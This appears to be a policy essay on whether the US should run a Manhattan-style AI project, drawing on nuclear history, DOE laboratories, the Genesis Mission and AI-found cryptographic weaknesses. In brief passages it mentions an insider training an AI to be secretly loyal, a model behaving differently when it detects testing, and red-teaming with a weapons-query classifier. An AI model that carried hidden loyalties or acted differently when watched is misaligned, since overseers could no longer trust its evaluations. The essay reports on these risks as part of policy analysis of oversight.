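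Berg and Ho estimate how large a training run a national project could carry out if it spent at the peak rate of the Apollo Moon programme, about 0.8% of GDP or $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths of the money would buy chips, with computing per dollar rising 30% a year. Running all the chips for 100 days at a realistic 40% of their capacity gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 and some two years ahead of trend. Gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply the 7.4 gigawatts the chips would need, which is more than New York City uses on average.

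Much of the gain would come from pooling compute, because Berg and Ho's assumed spending is roughly what companies were on course to spend anyway. They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Rival developers and ordinary customers would lose the use of those chips. Berg and Ho also warn that a very large run needs trial runs first, which take time regardless of funding. Compute is also only one way to improve a model. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his own proposal, which depends on rising compute costs.

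### Why the work went on after Germany fell behind

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists working in Birmingham, warned in 1940 that a uranium bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still saw no choice but to build one, because Germany might be doing so and only a similar weapon could deter it. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued.

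Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Historians know of no other scientist who quit for this reason, and Rotblat had to keep the reason from his colleagues. In a 1985 memoir he recalled asking them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

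The change of target from Germany to Japan was less sudden than it looks, since the committee supervising Groves had discussed bombing the Japanese fleet in May 1943. But the money already spent was also a reason to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending on the project was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. Germany surrendered in May, and Los Alamos tested the first bomb in July.

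In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to explain why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. He finds that they share several reasons with the people who built the bomb. They believe that discovery is inevitable, or that an enemy will get there first. States want the prestige. Some people foresee a catastrophe but cannot quite believe in it. In 1904, for example, the chemist Frederick Soddy described a weapon that could destroy the earth but thought it unlikely. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it.

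The nuclear record is weaker evidence for racing a rival than it seems. James Chadwick, later head of the British mission, concluded in 1941 that some country was bound to build a bomb, yet Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, did not. The Soviet Union did, partly because the American bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to expand a small programme enormously.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. This is truer of the start of a programme than of its end. Frisch and Peierls helped persuade a government that a bomb was practical, but Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not slow it.

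The reasoning behind the commission's AI proposal would make a programme even harder to stop. Kuiken told Axios he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies to tell them that China was ahead. On that assumption, even evidence like the Strasbourg papers would not justify stopping. A law creating an AI crash programme should therefore state in advance what finding would end it, and have someone outside the programme decide whether that finding has been made.

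Private finance gives AI development a momentum that the bomb project lacked. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, relays a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom in 2026 might well cause one. A government that took over AI development would inherit this problem, and officials who wanted to pause a dangerous training run would have to consider the effect on pension funds.

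### Proposals for a government AI project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation has the most official standing but the least detail. It includes the contracts and the DX rating, but no budget, deadline, director or safety condition. The same chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), finds that the United States leads in AI models and total compute, and that China is having "mixed success". Those findings could justify protecting a lead, but they are a weak basis for a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of being behind. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the commission's evidence "threadbare".

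When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks to confront and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer does not address whether either government could control it. He also accurately described the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry, but left out that the government owned what those contracts produced. DuPont handed over all the plutonium it made, whereas an AI company would keep its model and sell it to other customers unless its contract forbade this.

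Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller forecast in "The Project", the fourth part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps after AI helps a novice make a bioweapon or officials discover Chinese spies in the AI companies. The companies would merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, on terms like those of defence contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not think literal nationalisation is necessary. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm this project's leaders.

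He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also argues for it. He says that companies cannot keep out a determined state's spies, and that a chief executive should not command what amounts to an arsenal. A single project could also use part of its lead to pause and work on safety, which competing companies would find hard to coordinate. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further on security, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. If so, the labs need better protection, but the government could provide it without merging them.

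No merger had happened by early December 2026, and Anthropic's public offering has made one harder. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and public shareholders now own part of it. Belfield had already called nationalisation very unlikely, because the government would have to pay a market price in the trillions or seize the companies and fight them in court. The main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, but it is not designed for running a company.

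Belfield instead proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and partner countries pay in tiers that determine how much technology and work they receive. The AI partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, then train one frontier model as a pilot and test its safety thoroughly. If the pilot went well, the partnership would grow with each generation of chips and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, partly by getting preference in chip sales. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave.

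Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, while the national one is the most secure and the private one the most feasible. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. A stronger argument for including allies is that Washington needs their cooperation anyway, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. However, Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns, which makes it a discouraging model for a project that needs to move quickly.

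Nuclear history also gives allies a reason to be cautious about joining an American AI project. Aschenbrenner recommends the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model. In it, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later, Congress ended the sharing by passing the Atomic Energy Act, with most members unaware of the agreement, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. A government that joins an American AI project should insist on terms that Congress has approved.

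### Apollo as the alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, propose a programme modelled on Apollo instead. It would be open and civilian, and would help the whole country use AI, including by advising small businesses as agricultural extension offices advise farmers. It would also fund safety research, more electricity, and technical approaches that companies neglect. Their main reason is that a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. They add that a secret military programme would alarm the public, as they think nuclear power's link with weapons did, and would draw the United States into a contest of giant building projects, at which China excels.

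Apollo does not fit this plan very well. It too was a race against a rival, with one narrow goal and a deadline, and the flights to the Moon ended in 1972. It was also more expensive than Chessen and Martell suggest. They put both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% of GDP a year. Berg and Ho give the same figure for the Manhattan Project at its peak, but twice that for NASA at its peak. Most of what Chessen and Martell describe is a long-term policy for spreading a technology. It may be a good policy, but it would not settle who decides that a particular model is too dangerous to train or release.

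### Who would control a single project

Aschenbrenner and Forethought, a research organisation, both fear that one person could use superintelligence to seize power, but they draw opposite conclusions about merging the companies. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive is a greater danger than the American government, because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would remove the rivals best able to notice and expose abuses. A merger would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best models widely, so the people in charge could keep them for themselves, and it would tie the project closely to the president. Someone inside could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and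 few outside experts would be able to find out.

The case for a government project depends heavily on whether existing checks would still work. A general can restrain a government by refusing an order because the government needs generals. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in control of the same AI would also need fewer soldiers and officials, which weakens Aschenbrenner's case for relying on existing checks. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the main training and the safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, but doubts that such a powerful project would follow these rules.

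Forethought is less sure about the race with China. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause, but China might pool its own in response. Politicians who had merged the companies to beat China would also find a pause hard to defend. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target, and the Manhattan Project's tight security did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note. It has since published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), about a project shared between governments, but does not plan to continue that line of work.

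### What the government could add to private money

No investor would have paid for Oak Ridge in 1942, because the bomb had only one possible customer and nobody could be sure it would work. AI companies have paying customers and investors willing to put up tens of billions of dollars in a day, so the main reason for the state to pay doesn't apply. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two projects. Belfield expects clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies. That may yet happen, but in late 2026 it is a poor argument for an immediate government takeover.

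The Manhattan Project as a whole is therefore a warning for AI, but some of its methods are worth adapting, such as paying for several routes at once. Chessen and Martell note that private money goes overwhelmingly to one family of designs, and a government could back others, including some that are easier to control, for a small fraction of $122 billion a year. Priority ratings could speed up the supply of security equipment for data centres, or of power for safety research, as easily as they could speed up a race. The government can also require strong security at several companies, or make them get approval before training a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests.

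The case for a crash programme would be stronger if private funding collapsed while a rival state kept building. Congress could prepare by passing a law that authorises contracts in advance but lets them take effect only after it votes that the emergency has arrived. The same law would set the conditions for ending them.

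## Whether to build permanent national laboratories

A crash programme should end when it reaches its goal, but somebody has to look after what it built. For nuclear weapons that job went to permanent laboratories, whose scientists still tell the government each year whether the warheads are safe. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that a Manhattan Project for AI makes little sense because companies lead the field, but that the institutions the original project left behind could still help. He knows them well, having been deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014. A legislator who agrees has to decide whether the existing laboratories are enough or AI needs its own, and whether a new laboratory would build models or check other people's.

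### How the contractor-operated model works

The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, but the scientists work for a contractor, Triad National Security, rather than the government. The University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle set up Triad to run the laboratory, and it won the contract in 2018. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories this way, and federal employees staff the other one. Poneman counts more than 95,000 contractor staff and some 14,000 federal officials who, at least in theory, supervise them.

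The department reimburses the contractor's approved costs, including salaries, and adds a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 for a fee of less than $10 million a year. Its successor, a consortium that included the engineering company Bechtel, could earn several times as much, depending partly on the department's yearly grades. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and the department withheld about 90% of that year's fee.

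The government also carries most of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it pays the public's claims after a nuclear accident at a contractor's site, up to a legal limit, even if the contractor was negligent. Few companies would take the work otherwise. The Act covers only nuclear accidents, so a law creating an AI laboratory would have to specify who pays if a model escapes its operator's control and causes damage. Full indemnity would attract operators but weaken their financial reason to be careful.

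In principle, the department decides what a laboratory should achieve and the contractor decides how to achieve it. Directors can also spend a few percent of the budget on research they choose.

Having contractors run the laboratories was meant to let scientists give the government unwelcome advice, since a physicist employed by a university does not depend on a government official for promotion. It also freed the laboratories from civil service pay limits, which are now just below $200,000 a year for most federal employees. It provides continuity too, because most staff keep their jobs and pensions when a new contractor takes over.

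### A rival laboratory and a yearly signature

The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed it, but Livermore opened in California in September 1952. Its first two test devices produced far less energy than their designers expected, but within a few years the laboratory had designed a warhead light enough for a submarine-launched missile. The rivalry produced better designs, and more of them, because each laboratory had a reason to promote its own.

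Livermore became more valuable as a reviewer after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive testing. Designers could no longer resolve doubts about an ageing warhead by detonating one. Each laboratory now sends a team to assess the other's warheads, using its own computer codes and judgement. The teams can do this because they design warheads themselves and the government owns both laboratories' work and can order them to share it.

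AI companies have the skill to test each other's models but no common owner. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's released models and published what they found. But each company decided how much access to give, and neither could make the other fix anything. A government laboratory could review several competitors' models if it kept each company's secrets from the others. Poneman points to Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing reactor companies with their designs under strict confidentiality agreements and assigns separate teams of scientists to each company.

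The second feature worth borrowing is the annual assessment, which President Clinton introduced in 1995 and Congress made law in 2002. Every year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (which handles the non-nuclear parts of warheads) and the commander of the nuclear forces each write a report. Each director must say whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether an explosive test is needed to resolve any doubt. Before signing, the director has a team look for flaws in the assessment. The energy and defence secretaries can add comments but must pass the reports unchanged to the president, who sends them to Congress. Another law forbids officials to punish a director for giving the president or Congress a professional opinion on the weapons' safety.

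The procedure makes it hard for a politician to soften bad news or for a director to avoid giving it. One weakness is that the directors are judging weapons their own laboratories designed, so for AI the signature should come from someone outside the company that built the model.

AI models should be assessed more often than warheads. Warhead designs last for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so an assessment would have to precede each major release. The assessments also have to be narrower, because weapons scientists have data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, and nobody has a comparable basis for certifying that a model is "safe". An evaluator could say whether a model helps a novice make a particular kind of weapon, or whether its safeguards withstood expert attack for a given number of hours. Models are cheaper and easier to test repeatedly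 than warheads, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Good science, poor supervision

Official reviews have mostly praised the laboratories' science and criticised the way the government runs them. A 2014 congressional panel was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the nuclear forces. It judged that the scientists had kept the stockpile sound without explosive tests, but that the National Nuclear Security Administration had failed as a reform. Because the agency was only partly separate from the Department of Energy, officials in both gave orders and checked compliance, and nobody was clearly in charge. The panel wanted the energy secretary to take firm control, and it wanted to replace yearly performance awards, which encouraged contractors to collect points, with fixed fees.

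A commission on all 17 Department of Energy laboratories found in 2015 that more than 50 reviews over four decades had made many of the same complaints. The department had drifted from setting goals to prescribing methods, and the laboratories spent money and time on approvals. The commission still thought the laboratories were good value. It recommended keeping warhead design skills in separate, independent laboratories to give leaders more confidence in the stockpile.

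Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a pellet of fusion fuel, shows both the strengths and the drawbacks of permanent national laboratories. It opened in 2009, years late, and cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the early estimate. In December 2022 it produced the first laboratory fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

Laboratory managers benefit from lighter supervision, so their complaints deserve some skepticism. Officials also added much of the paperwork after accidents and security failures, and an AI laboratory holding dangerous models would have some of both. Its founding law can at least name one official who answers for it. Congress failed to do this with the NNSA, and doing it here would have no downside.

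### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, which involves all 17 laboratories. The executive order compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis began with 26 "challenges". The number of challenges has since risen to 33.

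In practice Genesis is a research grant programme with a shared computing platform. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for projects and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). It chose 278 in July. National laboratories lead 87 of them, fewer than a third, while universities lead 168, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

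Most of the awards are small. All but one of the July projects received between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months' work, with a chance to compete for $6 million to $15 million afterwards, according to Wang's *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* ("US 'Genesis Mission' announces first AI research awards") (2026), which draws on the journal Science. The exception was Prometheus, a $60 million project under Idaho National Laboratory to speed up the design, licensing and running of reactors. Other teams work on rare-earth extraction, chips for extreme environments and the electricity grid. In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards and six small ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That announcement gives the first-year total as 297, although the two announcements add up to 296.

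Funding for the Genesis Mission comes from many sources. Zhang (2025) reported the first awards in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, and Wilkinson (2026) described the funding situation a year later in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Some of the funding items may overlap.

| Item | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, largely to national laboratories | $320 million | Announced in December 2025 |
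| Call for research projects | $293 million | Department chose 278 projects in July |
| Twelve larger projects | $159 million | Announced in October |
| Contributions from industry partners | $2.5 billion | Committed as computing, model access, tokens and other help |
| Federal agencies' contributions | Over $5 billion | Committed by about 15 agencies |
| White House request for a new AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress refused it |
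| Senate draft for Genesis work in 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Congress had not voted on it |

The industry contributions are more than five times the Senate's proposed annual ceiling. Many are in kind, so the total depends on how they are priced. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports, for example, that Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Wang notes that the White House did not say where the $5 billion would come from or over what period agencies would spend it.

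Researchers complain that Genesis is taking money from other science. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported in April that about 10% of existing research budgets in the department's $8.4 billion Office of Science would go to the mission. In a petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, nuclear physicists protested that officials had told them to expect cuts of a third to most of their research budgets. They blamed this partly on the lack of dedicated funding for Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes that his office is diverting research funds. The department has said that money may return to researchers through future awards.

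Both sides can be partly right. IFP found that most of the early funding came from the department's regular appropriations, so it could have paid for something else. Physicists who win Genesis grants get some of that money back, but those who have little use for AI in their work probably do not. Jaki Noronha-Hostler, a physicist at the University of Illinois quoted by Wang, asked whether the money would come only from existing machine-learning research or also from theorists and people who build experiments. The department could answer by publishing each programme's grant spending before and after the change. The dispute matters for a future AI laboratory because Congress can announce one without funding it, and the other laboratories would then bear the cost.

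Genesis does not govern AI risk in general. Its order sets security rules for the mission's own computers, data and users, and one of the mission's challenges concerns keeping nuclear materials from spreading. Genesis gives the department no power to inspect a company's model or delay a release. It may even add to the need for oversight, because the NNSA has asked industry to help it develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", according to the agency's announcement.

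### How the laboratories test commercial models

Testing for danger is a separate and much smaller activity. The NNSA leads the government's evaluations of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security. The laboratories have an advantage here because a tester has to know how to build a bomb to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. A company cannot lawfully hold this data without clearance, and the government will not provide it as training text.

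Anthropic and the NNSA found a way around this. Red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous answers from a model, began in 2024, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool*. After a year of these tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development and gave it to Anthropic without the secrets behind it. Anthropic used the list to train a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying, much as a spam filter sorts email.

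The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives an overall accuracy of 96%. The two figures are consistent if about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic. If a test includes 100 harmless prompts and produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean up to 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on Claude and says early data suggest it works well there. But the test prompts were synthetic, and a careful weapons scientist might not show any of the listed signs.

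Nuclear weapons may be the area where this help matters least. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) notes that physical barriers and established security reduce the nuclear risk from AI in a way that has no equivalent in biology or cybersecurity. The Forum represents AI companies, but the point is right, because a would-be bomb maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while an attacker who gets a working cyberattack from a model needs only a computer. The laboratories have biologists and computer security specialists, and the department coordinates government assessments of chemical and biological threats, but the laboratories don't monopolize knowledge in those fields as they do in nuclear weapons.

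Most companies now deal first with a different body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Outsiders cannot judge how good the classified tests are. AIP reported that CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and a laboratory with a permanent staff and a long contract handles that kind of disruption better.

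### What an AI laboratory would need

A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would have to compete with AI companies for chips and people. IFP advises the Department of Energy not to try to lead, because industry spends so much more on computing, and suggests that it coordinate and take on early risks instead. The department's slow pace is another obstacle. Poneman writes that it has traditionally built supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD release new AI chips every year. The department brought its Lux machine online in under a year, which shows that it can move faster, but one quick purchase does not provide a steady supply of new chips.

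Testing a model takes far less computing than training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on one takes about six. A model with 100 billion weights might need 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a laboratory gave it 100,000 tasks and it produced 100,000 tokens on each, the tests would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one three-thousandth as many. Retraining a model to see whether its safeguards can be removed takes more computing than these tests, but still only a small part of what the developer used.

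Pay is a harder problem. Contractor-operated laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but federal law limits the salary a contractor can charge the government to roughly $700,000 a year, with exceptions for scientists and engineers. AI companies have offered their most sought-after researchers tens of millions of dollars, much of it in shares. A testing laboratory needs fewer such people than a developer does. It could also hire them for two or three years at a time, provided they sold their shares and did not assess a former employer. Access to secret data and to problems that no company works on would attract some of them. Most of the staff could be weapons designers, biologists and security experts, whom AI companies pay far less.

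The most serious objection is the laboratories' growing dependence on the companies. OpenAI's models run on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos that all the NNSA laboratories share, according to NNSA (2025). The Albuquerque Journal reported that the agreement would give up to 15,000 scientists access. If testers at Los Alamos found a serious fault in a new OpenAI model, their colleagues might lose a tool they use every day, and their department might offend one of its partners in Genesis. Companies also grant testing access by agreement and can give less to an evaluator they find awkward. The Department of Energy would both promote AI and judge its safety, the combination that led Congress to divide the AEC.

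Congress could reduce the problem by paying for tests out of a separate appropriation that partners cannot supplement. Livermore and Los Alamos could each test the most capable models independently, then compare results. Their directors would sign the findings with the same protection from reprisal that they have when assessing warheads. The existing laboratories could do all this because they already have cleared staff, secure computers and decades of practice at keeping competitors' secrets apart. A separate AI laboratory would make more sense if most of the danger turned out to come from the models' own behaviour, about which weapons designers have no special knowledge, or if the companies stopped letting the government test their models and Congress would not compel them.

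## When researchers should withhold results themselves

Physicists kept some results about nuclear fission secret before any law required it. They first tried in February 1939, more than three years before the Army took over bomb research and seven years before Congress created the Restricted Data category. AI companies now face a similar choice. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not publish their methods. The benefit of withholding a result depends largely on who else could reach it and how soon.

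### Szilard's campaign and Joliot-Curie's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler came to power, worried about nuclear explosives before anyone had discovered fission. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, and by 1936 the British government had agreed to keep the patent secret, according to the research group AI Impacts. In early 1939 he was at Columbia University, where physicists were measuring how many neutrons each fission releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard began asking physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish these measurements, because he feared that Germany would use them.

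His plan let physicists keep the credit for their discoveries. As Quist describes it, they would send a paper to a journal as usual to establish its date and ask the journal to hold it back. Most American and British physicists in the field were receptive, and the editors of the major journals agreed.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, did not agree to withhold results. In early April his group cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work. The Americans then released their own papers, and on 22 April the French group estimated in *Nature* that each fission releases three or four neutrons. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry that uranium might make an explosive far stronger than any in use. Quist attributes the plan's failure partly to poor communication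 with Joliot-Curie and partly to disagreement among the Americans.

Joliot-Curie stopped publishing on the subject after war broke out in September. The next month his group left a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences, establishing the note's date without revealing its contents.

In the United States, Szilard kept pressing. The government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling publication, and at its meeting on 27 April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit. The physicist Gregory Breit then got the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government, to set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals published them. The reviews began in June 1940, 18 months before the United States entered the war. Sensitive papers went only to a few researchers, and the journals were to print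 them later with their original dates.

### What the graphite measurement was worth

Probably the most important paper the physicists withheld reported how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, and in natural uranium too many of them are captured by uranium-238. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and available by the ton. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured its absorption at Columbia and found it low enough for a reactor. The plutonium reactors at Hanford later used graphite as their moderator. Fermi agreed to keep the figure secret, although Szilard later recalled that Fermi had lost his temper when asked.

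Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained traces of boron. The German project turned to heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway, and never had enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks German efforts might have gone very differently if the scientists had seen the American result. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the boron problem in 1941, and army officials decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. The American result would have strengthened Hanle's case but would not have reduced the cost of purification.

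The physicists also withheld a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making plutonium from uranium-238. This did less good, because in July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new explosive. A good theorist could reach that idea from published physics, but the graphite figure required a careful measurement on very pure material.

### How Flerov noticed the silence

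In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. He and his co-author announced it in the American journal *Physical Review* and were surprised to get no response. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he looked through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found nothing new on fission, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing altogether. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

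The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that autumn. Spies had already sent Moscow a British report on the bomb, so it is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. But his reasoning was sound, because even when Breit's committee kept individual results out of print, outsiders could still notice that a busy field had stopped publishing.

### Grace's study of Szilard

People sometimes cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. In a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, Katja Grace examined whether that was true and what people worried about AI might learn from it. She used original documents, histories and interviews, including her April 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

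MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's conclusions about Szilard. He correctly predicted the chain reaction, the power of the bomb and its possible role in a war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His efforts to withhold papers were more successful and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered. He and Einstein alerted Roosevelt in 1939, which led to the uranium committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Hatz describes Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best.

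That verdict is fair about the outcome but a little too harsh on the decision. In 1940 Szilard could not have known that Germany would fall behind, and withholding a few papers did the Allies very little harm, because the people who needed them could still read them. In its summary, MIRI also overstates the effect of Joliot-Curie's publication by saying that it caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad made their own measurements of the neutrons that same spring. If the Paris group had joined the agreement, the delay would probably have been months, not years.

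### One attack published, another withheld

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) recounts that HAWK's designers, some of them at Leiden, had entered it in a US government contest for signatures that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

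According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry, and then published everything, including working code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Publishing everything was the right choice because nobody was relying on HAWK, and the contest existed to find such flaws before anyone relied on it. The cryptographer Green adds in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack only extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Someone else could therefore have found it.

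In its July post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that people were using. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in such cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the government's newer "post-quantum" standards did not share the weaknesses.

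Withholding the methods was reasonable, since replacing cryptography across the internet takes years and a published attack would help criminals at once. But the companies had to disclose that a problem existed, because people who run computer systems will not hurry to replace their cryptography unless someone tells them it is weak. Fermi could keep even the existence of the graphite figure secret because nobody had to repair anything in response to it.

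The warning revealed a good deal. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of sensitive government systems to switch to the new standards immediately. The same day Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the notice with the agency's standing advice and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Like Flerov, he worked from what an official source left out. He may be wrong, but anyone looking for the weakness now has a place to start.

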